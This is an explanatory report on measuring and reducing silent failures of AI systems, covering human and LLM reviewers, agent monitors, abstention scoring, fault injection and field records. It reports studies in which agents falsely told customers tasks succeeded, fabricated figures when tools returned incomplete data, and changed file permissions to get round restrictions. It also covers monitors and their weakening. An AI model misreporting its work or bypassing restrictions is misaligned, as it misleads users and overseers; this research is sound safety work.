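The silent-failure rate is the share of tasks that end in a silent failure:

Silent-failure rate = failure rate × (1 − share of failures flagged)

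Here is a new pair of systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5% | 2% |
| Share of failures flagged | 90% | 20% |
| Silent-failure rate | 0.5% | 1.6% |

System B fails less than half as often as System A, but it has more than three times as many silent failures. Its reviewers would have to flag 75% of its failures to bring the number of silent failures down to System A's level. The share of failures flagged is similar to the diagnostic coverage of an industrial sensor, except that it also includes failures caught by people and other programs.

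A reviewer who flagged every output would leave no silent failures, so the formula should be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs that the reviewer flags. If System A's reviewer flags 10% of good outputs, 1,000 tasks produce 45 correct flags and 95 false alarms.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching the same reliability target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

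### People reviewing AI output

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If reviewers catch 30% of failures, a system that fails on 5% of tasks has a silent-failure rate of 3.5%.

One reason people miss errors is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured its effect in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers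 had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included evaluating AI output critically.

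Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came from the researchers, not from a working AI product.

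*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's real errors. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%), and the result depended heavily on the sources:

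| Physician's view of CORA's sources | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported CORA's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

A source could be about the right disease without establishing the answer, and physicians seem to have abandoned what they knew because a source was there. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so harder questions might explain part of the difference. The 65% is also a generous estimate of how many errors physicians would catch, because it excludes those who had answered the question wrong themselves and so were less likely to recognise CORA's mistake.

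Some AI tools seem to cause little harm of this kind. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the researchers counted 12 in which adopting its wrong answer did harm. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have made some of the same mistakes without help.

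*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which participants looked for errors in a record of an agent's steps. Participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Asking reviewers whether they liked the display could therefore easily mislead a company into thinking it had made oversight safer.

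A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the three models may have found them easier to spot than the mistakes language models tend to share.

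### Scrutiny of more accurate systems

As a system improves, its reviewers see fewer errors and may stop looking for them. Wu and colleagues raise this concern about medical AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

The experimental support comes mostly from other tasks. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label images. They missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and in one study they missed more than half when 10% of the images contained a target. Combining several people's labels then raised the miss rate, because a majority vote is usually wrong when each voter is more likely than not to be wrong.

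AI reviewers can behave similarly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 5.5 the true error rate in AI-written financial briefs before it checked the briefs' figures. It looked up fewer figures when the error rate was lower.

Reduced scrutiny can cancel out an improvement in accuracy, but mainly where reviewers were already catching most failures. A new version of System A that halved the failure rate to 2.5% would still have a silent-failure rate of 0.5% if reviewers caught 80% of failures instead of 90%. If another system also had a 5% failure rate but its reviewers caught only 30% of failures, its silent-failure rate would be 3.5%. Halving its failure rate would lower the silent-failure rate to at most 2.5%, even if reviewers stopped checking altogether.

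The number of tasks can also grow. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications. The agency then grants 50% more harmful approvals.

### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers plant errors so that they know how many there were, since ordinary records leave out the errors that everyone missed.

Planting errors makes them much more common than they would be in a good product. In both trials with planted diagnostic errors, half of the recommendations shown to some or all of the physicians were wrong. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, those physicians probably caught a larger share than they would in practice. Participants also know they are being studied and may read more carefully than they would on a busy ward. But they could also do worse than in practice, because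 they can't examine a patient or ask a colleague, and no one is harmed if they are wrong.

Chanda and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using a model's natural errors, and they did not tell participants to expect any. But natural errors are uncommon, so their main finding about sources is based on 48 decisions.

The randomised trials are therefore good evidence that wrong advice lowers physicians' accuracy and that a particular warning can help, but weak evidence of what share of failures the doctors at a given hospital would catch. The hospital could estimate that share by adding known errors to a few draft letters during normal work and removing any that the doctors miss before the letters go out.

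### Language models as checkers

People are slow and expensive reviewers, so many developers have a language model check each output. Fox and colleagues tested such "judges" on clinical notes written from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed in one error (a missing, added or altered fact). Each judge read the transcript and a note and gave a verdict or a score.

The judges were good at spotting content that should not have been there. The best of the eight basic designs scored the flawed note below its correct twin 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The figure for omissions was 68% when the missing fact was critical, 59% when it was less important and 57% when it was peripheral. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to catch because they leave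 the model no text to examine. By contrast, the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

In practice a judge sees one note, without a correct twin. The results below are for omissions of every severity, and the last two columns assume that 100 notes in every 1,000 have one:

| How the judge works | Omissions caught | False-alarm rate | Real flags per 1,000 notes | False alarms per 1,000 notes |
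|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 42 | 289 |
| Score from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 8 | 59 |
| One prompt that lists the facts, then looks for each | 36.9% | 6.2% | 37 | 56 |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 25 | 24 |

The first two judges were barely better than flagging notes at random. Rewording the question or changing the threshold raised or lowered both rates together. The last two did better because the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. They still missed about two thirds to three quarters of the omissions.

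These figures depend on the model. The basic judges ran on one GPT model with its reasoning turned off, while a Gemini model caught about 20% of omissions with false alarms below 4%. Fox also works for Composo, whose judge was among those tested but did no better on omissions than the rest.

Omissions were also the hardest errors to find in scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Pooling reviewers looks very effective, but it would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

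### Checks before an action

A checker that reads a finished note can leave the correction to a doctor, but when an agent writes directly into a hospital's records, the check has to come before the entry takes effect. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested this with six agents on simulated radiology paperwork, such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. Many cases included a misleading document, such as a letter that named the wrong side of the body.

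Each agent worked through 91 versions of the cases under three arrangements, which made 1,638 runs in all. The researchers counted runs with at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect a patient's care:

| Safeguard | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a language-model checker added | 13.2% |

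The two safeguards together removed about a third of these runs. Because there were only 48 underlying cases, the reduction is reasonably clear when averaged across the six agents but too uncertain to establish for any one agent.

About two thirds of the 595 actions blocked under the last arrangement were correct. These false alarms did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed properly, because an agent could revise a blocked action and try again. They would be a greater burden in a hospital where a person had to review each block.

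Catching an error did not always prevent harm either. Among the runs with at least one justified block, 24% still ended with a high-severity error. In some, the agent deleted only the statement the safeguard had flagged and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content. The silent-failure formula treats flagged failures as harmless, so a tester should also measure what happens after the flag.

Eminovic and colleagues tried a stronger checker for two of the agents, replacing a small model called Gemma-4-31B with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The stronger checker blocked about half as many actions but did not reduce the errors further. The researchers think the remaining errors come from false content that looks well supported, which a more capable model may also accept.

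### The system's own confidence

The easiest way to detect failures would be for the system itself to express doubt when it was about to be wrong. This requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, matters less.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, stating 99% confidence for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. It is overconfident, but a rule that sends every answer with confidence below 97% to a person would catch all ten errors. A developer can also fix its calibration by adjusting its stated confidence to match past results. No such adjustment would help identify the errors of a system that states the same confidence every time.

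In the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, discrimination improved on customer service tasks but not on GAIA.

Agents also report whether they have finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared these reports with what happened in 9,876 simulated customer service runs by eight model families. In one kind of failure, an agent told a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it.

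| Type of task | Runs that failed | Failures the agent admitted | Failures reported as successes | False reports of success, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 22% | 38% | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 22% | 28% | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 11% | 79% | 3% | 0.4% |

The remaining failures ended in an ambiguous message. In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked, which may explain why false reports were so rare. Telecom was the only setting with such a check, so other differences between the tasks could also be responsible. In a separate set of personal-app tasks, older models wrote a final status to a database, and 75.8% of the failures with a recorded status were marked as successes.

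Advani then had five language models judge the customer service runs. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the correct solution, and confident closing messages tended to mislead them. A simple statistical program trained to recognize words that accompany false reports scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The program would need retraining for other kinds of task.

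A developer can also run a system repeatedly and check whether it gives the same answer, without relying on what it states about itself. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of language models a clinician's plan containing harmful steps, and ran each case 20 times. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that could have led to death. When the researchers kept only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs, the figure fell to 5.3%. The same filter reduced the figure for moderately harmful steps from 54.6% to 23.0%.

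This filter works when a harmful suggestion appears in only some runs. It can't remove an error the model makes every time, and it discards useful advice that appears in fewer than half the runs.

### Real-time detection in agents

Twenty runs and a vote may be practical for a diagnosis, but probably not for every step an agent takes. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which the non-profit Partnership on AI published in September 2025, proposes matching the amount of monitoring to the danger. Real-time failure detection here means automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works and can stop it or call a person.

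The report bases how much monitoring an agent needs on three factors. The first is how serious a failure would be, from a badly written web page to a threat to someone's health. The second is whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, which is possible in a test environment but not after a payment or a deletion. The third is how much freedom the agent has, for example whether it has a lasting memory or can choose its own tools. Agents with high stakes, irreversible actions and a lot of freedom need several layers of detection.

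Applying the categories still requires judgement. The report gives summarising content as an example of low stakes and tasks that affect health as an example of high stakes, and a system that summarises medical records fits both. The clinic would have to judge the stakes by the consequences of leaving an allergy out of a summary, rather than by the type of task.

Monitoring can cost as much as running the agent, and badly tuned alarms may overwhelm the people who receive them or miss critical failures. The agent that maintains a customer database, for example, handles 1,000 tasks and issues one wrong command a day. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of good tasks, employees get about ten false alarms for every wrong command. If the company monitors only the 50 tasks a day that could destroy data, they get one false alarm every two days. The benefit depends on choosing the right 50, which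 should include changes to the database's retention period.

Partnership on AI treats this kind of monitoring as something developers and regulators still have to build. In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) found in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature system existed for monitoring the number and complexity of agents in use. A later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the software that companies use to build agents does not consistently produce the records needed for monitoring.

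The agents are also changing. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release and tracks how well monitors can catch them doing something undesirable. In December 2026 its researchers reported that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). A company that replaces the model inside its agent should therefore measure its monitor's miss rate again, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

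## Tests of whether a system fails safely

Noticing a failure helps only if the system can then do something safe. Railway engineers solved this problem for signals with the track circuit. A small electric current runs through the rails and holds a relay in place, and the signal can show green only while the relay is held. A train's wheels divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken rail, a cut wire or a dead battery usually has the same effect. The equipment doesn't have to diagnose the fault, because any loss of current to the relay turns the signal red.

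Engineers call this fail-safe design. A dead man's switch applies the same idea to the driver, who has to hold down a handle or pedal. If the driver lets go, the brakes come on. The switch works only for the failures its designers thought of. A driver who collapses onto the pedal, for example, may keep it pressed.

Both devices rely on a stopped train being safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, perhaps with fewer functions, until the aircraft has landed. The same machine can need both kinds of design. A driverless car can stop safely in a car park, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway could kill someone.

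### Safe states for AI

An AI system can respond to trouble in at least five ways, and none of them is safe everywhere:

| Response | Example | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The summariser shows the full record and no summary | The patient needs an answer immediately |
| Ask | The database agent asks which records the engineer means | The engineer doesn't know that live data has moved |
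| Hand over | The agent passes the task to an employee | Nobody is paying attention |
| Undo | The agent restores deleted records from a backup | Another program has already used the wrong data |
| Stop | The agent makes no further changes | Half of the records are in the old system and half in the new |

Pan and colleagues would count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or passes the case to a person. They also want evaluators to measure recovery, including how long it takes to detect and repair a failure and how often attempts to undo it work. An ordinary success rate doesn't account for any of this.

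### A scoring rule for abstention

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model scores higher by guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let t be the confidence above which the tester wants the model to answer, and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects:

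Score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when:

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

p > t

At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed printing this rule in the instructions of existing benchmarks. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

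The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets ten of them right:

| | Abstains when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Score at t = 0.5 | 60 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Score at t = 0.9 | 60 | 70 − 270 = −200 |

A company can set the confidence threshold t according to how much harm its model's errors do. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, both compared with abstaining, the penalty for a wrong answer should be L and t should be L/(1 + L). When L is 24, the model should answer only if it is more than 96% sure, and when L is 1,000, only if it is more than 99.9% sure. The threshold is useful only if the model's confidence is well calibrated and is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

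### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong at this stage, even if the data contains no mistakes.

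Developers then train the model further, and could teach it to say that it doesn't know. But they also want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but a fair answer containing invented facts might still have scored higher under its marking guide. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests for made-up answers won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding such answers.

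The mathematics is sound, but it shows that an incentive exists, not how large its effect is. Developers who face the same benchmarks have produced models that guess at very different rates. Other incentives may matter too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so a model could learn to state guesses confidently even if every benchmark penalised this.

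Guessing is also sometimes useful. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, gives the example of coding, where a programmer can run doubtful code and discard it if it fails. A patient can't easily test a doubtful dose of medicine this way.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats all errors as equally bad. They considered matching the penalty to the real harm but thought it impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the application and the user. An explicit threshold at least specifies what is expected of every model. A tester can vary the threshold and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

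### Wrong answers and refusals on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that were not correct, including refusals

In autumn 2026, when Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort did not know an answer, it nearly always declined to give one, and it gave a wrong answer 4% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the rate of wrong answers in such cases was 59%, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked that model second for accuracy.

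GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate applies only to the questions it did not answer correctly. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, a 59% rate applies to the other 25%, so about 15% of all its answers are wrong. The rate is easy to mistake for a share of all answers, as the news article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* did when it reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for a single model. Those figures would add up to 142%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so about 40% of all its answers were wrong.

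The rate can also rise while a model improves. If accuracy goes from 60% to 80% and the hallucination rate from 50% to 60%, wrong answers fall from 20% of all questions to 12%. A low rate doesn't prove ability, since a model that refuses every question scores 0%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Accuracy and the hallucination rate are most informative together. In the launch results in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both had 39% accuracy, but the hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%. The benchmark's index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero, so Grok 4 scores about 0 and GPT-5 about −10. This is the scoring rule with t = 0.5, which is a low threshold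 for medicine.

### Fault injection

Factual questions test whether a model abstains when it lacks knowledge. An agent may also have to handle a failed tool or a late reply. In fault injection, testers cause such problems on purpose and record whether the agent recovers, stops or does damage. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the related practice of "chaos engineering" to Netflix, which deliberately caused failures in its running service to check that it would keep working.

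The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly coped with faulty tools, but the faults in those tests may have been mild. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used harsher faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that connect models to tools, then injected the reported kinds of fault in the same proportions. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

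Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished when faults were injected, compared with 95–100% without faults, so the faults lowered scores mainly by making the agents' work worse rather than by stopping it. The larger of the two models tested kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Both models belonged to the same open-weight family, so this result may not hold for the strongest models. The scores don't predict everyday performance, because 91% of the injected faults were permanent. People are more likely to report a tool that stays broken than one that fails once, which is why Iannillo and colleagues call their mix of faults a stress profile.

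Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran the most direct test of safe failure in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, and injected nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. A run could end with a correct answer, an honest failure (the agent reported a problem or gave no result) or a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact). In one fabrication, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750.

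| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication | Fabrications as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% | 32% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of its failures were fabrications. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded about half as often as Claude Haiku but fabricated at nearly the same rate, because it was much more likely to report that it had failed.

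The type of fault mattered more than the choice of agent. Runs ended in fabrication 38.3% of the time when a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, but only 15.3% of the time when the computer denied access to a file. With access denied, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because the incomplete-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

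Kaynar and colleagues then varied only the content of the faulty reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was empty and 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal. This is good evidence that agents fabricate mainly because they don't notice anything is wrong. Telling them never to invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not reduce it for incomplete data.

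A separate monitor helped more. Its code checked whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tools' replies or followed from them, and a stronger model looked for other problems. If the monitor rejected an answer, the agent could revise it once. Correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With incomplete data, though, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor ran only after a visible error, and a total calculated from half the rows would pass its number check because it matches the rows the agent received.

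The track circuit suggests a better remedy. If every reply had to include the table's row count, the agent's software could reject any reply with fewer rows. Missing data would then cause a visible error, just as a cut wire causes a red signal.

Other experiments have found a similar pattern, in which agents handle outright failures better than faulty output. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of ten trials when a tool failed to run, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data. AgentChaos, a project cited by Pan and colleagues, injects faults into the language model's replies. Agents usually retried after a crash, but shortened replies passed unnoticed from one step to the next and did the most harm. Fault-diagnosis methods correctly identified a shortened reply only 4.3% of the time.

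The AgentChaos website also compares four agent designs, each tested with four language models. MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed series of steps, lost the most accuracy with every model (46 to 49 percentage points on one coding test), but the order of the other three designs changed between models. These figures support a weaker conclusion than the website's claims that an agent's design determines how robust it is and that the ranking of designs was identical with all four models.

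Agents do not always have a fair chance to detect a fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the fault before the agent acts on it, only afterwards, or not at all. Two runs can therefore have the same fault and the same bad result even though only one agent ignored a warning. A developer would need to fix that agent, but give the other one better information.

Pan and colleagues add that most of these studies use simulated tasks and faults constructed by researchers, so the results cannot yet show how often systems fail in normal use.

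### Actions that nobody can undo

Most of these experiments grade an answer or a piece of code, which someone can still reject, unlike a payment that has already been sent. If an agent pays a supplier and the bank's confirmation doesn't arrive, the agent can't tell whether the payment failed or only the confirmation did. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the supplier may go unpaid.

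Programmers often guard against double payments by making the request idempotent, so that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The bank might give each payment a reference number and ignore repeats. This works only if the agent reuses the number when it resends the request, and it doesn't recover money sent to the wrong supplier.

A test of such an agent has to examine the bank account as well as the agent's final message. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) takes this approach, injecting faults into agents' actions and measuring the effects on the target system. With the payment agent, a tester would delay the confirmation, then count missing, duplicate and wrong payments and check how many the agent reported.

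Recovery can be dangerous when an agent bypasses a restriction to achieve it. In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues made files unreadable, and letting agents change the files' permissions raised DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct results from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions was right in that experiment because the locked file was a fault. In a hospital, someone may have locked the file to protect a patient's privacy, and the same behaviour would be a breach. A fault-injection test should therefore include restrictions that the agent is supposed to respect, and count bypassing them as a failure.

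Less evidence has been published on irreversible actions than on wrong answers. Pan and colleagues recommend requiring approval for such actions until the safeguards have been shown to work in real use. They also want the approval check to run outside the agent, where the agent can't alter or disable it.

### A simple backup controller

Where stopping or waiting for approval isn't enough, engineers can pair a complex controller with a simple one they trust. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks for danger and switches control to the simple one early enough to prevent an accident. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

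Suppose a hospital has a robot cart that delivers medicines, and a neural network chooses its route and speed. The backup only applies the brakes. If v is the cart's speed, r the time needed to react and a the rate at which the brakes slow it, the cart needs this distance to stop:

Stopping distance = v × r + v²/(2a)

At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 3 metres: 1 metre before braking starts and 2 metres while braking. At that speed, the monitor must brake whenever an obstacle is within 3 metres. If the sensor's range is only 1.5 metres, the monitor must also limit the speed to 1.3 metres per second. Engineers can check this rule without understanding the neural network. They can also test it by replacing the network's commands with a command to drive at a wall.

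The backup still depends on its sensor. If the monitor and the neural network use the same camera, and that camera can't detect a glass door, the cart hits the door. This is a common-cause failure, and a separate bumper switch would protect the cart better than a second program reading the same images.

Braking is also an unusually easy task for a backup. A drone's backup has to be able to fly it to a place where it can land. No simple program can write a discharge summary, but one could copy the allergy list and current prescriptions from the hospital's database. This would help the doctor less than a good summary, but more than no summary at all.

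### The costs of abstaining and handing over

A system can appear safer by abstaining more often. Suppose the summariser handles 100 patients a day and abstains on 20 of them, and a doctor needs ten extra minutes for each of those 20. That adds more than three hours of work a day. If 18 of the 20 summaries would have been correct, the extra work avoids only two errors, which is worthwhile if the errors are missing allergies but not if they are misspelled street names. Abstaining can also injure patients directly, as the evidence on errors of omission shows.

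Evaluators can use the scoring rule to help decide whether a safeguard is too cautious. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built reduced Claude Haiku's fabrications by 6.9 percentage points but also reduced its correct results by 5.7 points. The monitor therefore improves the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 5.7/6.9, or 0.83, which corresponds to a threshold of about 45%. Most hospitals would accept this tradeoff, but someone collecting ideas for a story might not. Evaluators should report both how many tasks a system attempts and its error rate on those tasks, so that buyers can make this calculation.

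Handing control to a person has a different weakness, because the person may not be ready. Gutfraind and Bier give human intervention as an example of a safe state for software built on language models, which is reasonable if the software can wait. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 300 metres in ten seconds, and a Boeing test pilot took longer than that to respond to a fault in a simulator. A car that asks its driver to take over must therefore keep driving safely until the driver does, and be able to slow down and pull over if the driver never responds.

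If the agent that maintains a customer database requests approval at two in the morning and nobody replies, the system should treat the silence as a refusal. When someone does approve a request, they may be doing so out of habit. The company can check for this by planting a few dangerous requests that a separate program will block, just as a hospital could plant errors in draft letters. It should also measure how long employees take to make the right decision, since a quick click on "approve" may mean that they have stopped reading.

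## Failure records from deployed systems

A company that plants dangerous requests learns how its employees handle failures it has already thought of. Records from normal use, which engineers call field records, can also reveal failures that nobody thought to plant. Field records include crash reports, monitoring logs, complaints and court cases.

The number of failures in a field record depends on four things:

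Recorded failures = amount of use × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose a hospital's summariser writes 10,000 summaries a year and 1% of them contain a serious error. If staff notice 20% of the errors and report half of those, the record will contain 10 errors. It would contain 20 if the hospital used the system twice as much, if the system's error rate doubled, if a new pharmacy check doubled the share of errors noticed, or if staff reported every error they noticed. Only the doubled error rate would be a reason to complain to the supplier.

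To turn a failure count into a rate, the hospital has to divide it by the amount of use, which engineers call exposure. A car's exposure is usually measured in miles. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring an AI agent's exposure in hours of work or tool calls, but note that developers rarely record either alongside failures.

### Reporting, analysis and correction

Engineers use field records in a loop called FRACAS, short for failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Someone reports a failure and the conditions in which it happened. An engineer looks for the cause, the team makes a change, and the case stays open until later records show that the change worked. For AI, Pan and colleagues would count retraining a model or narrowing its permissions as a repair.

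Checking whether a repair worked takes more data than people tend to expect. Suppose the agent that maintains a customer database issued 12 wrong commands in 12,000 tasks before a repair and four in 8,000 tasks afterwards. The count fell by two thirds, but the rate only halved, from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 tasks. At the old rate, 8,000 tasks would produce four or fewer wrong commands about 10% of the time, so the company should keep the case open.

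Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, issued a recall in late 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. It had updated the software before the recall, but the school district reported further violations after the update.

### Disengagements in California

Self-driving cars have the most thorough field records of any AI system, partly because California makes companies report how far their test cars drive and every disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) describes a disengagement as a failure of the technology or a situation in which the test driver has to take over to stay safe.

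Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They modelled each company's expected number in month t as:

Expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the company's initial rate per mile, and β measures how the rate changes each month. The intervals below follow from their published estimates and standard errors:

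| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
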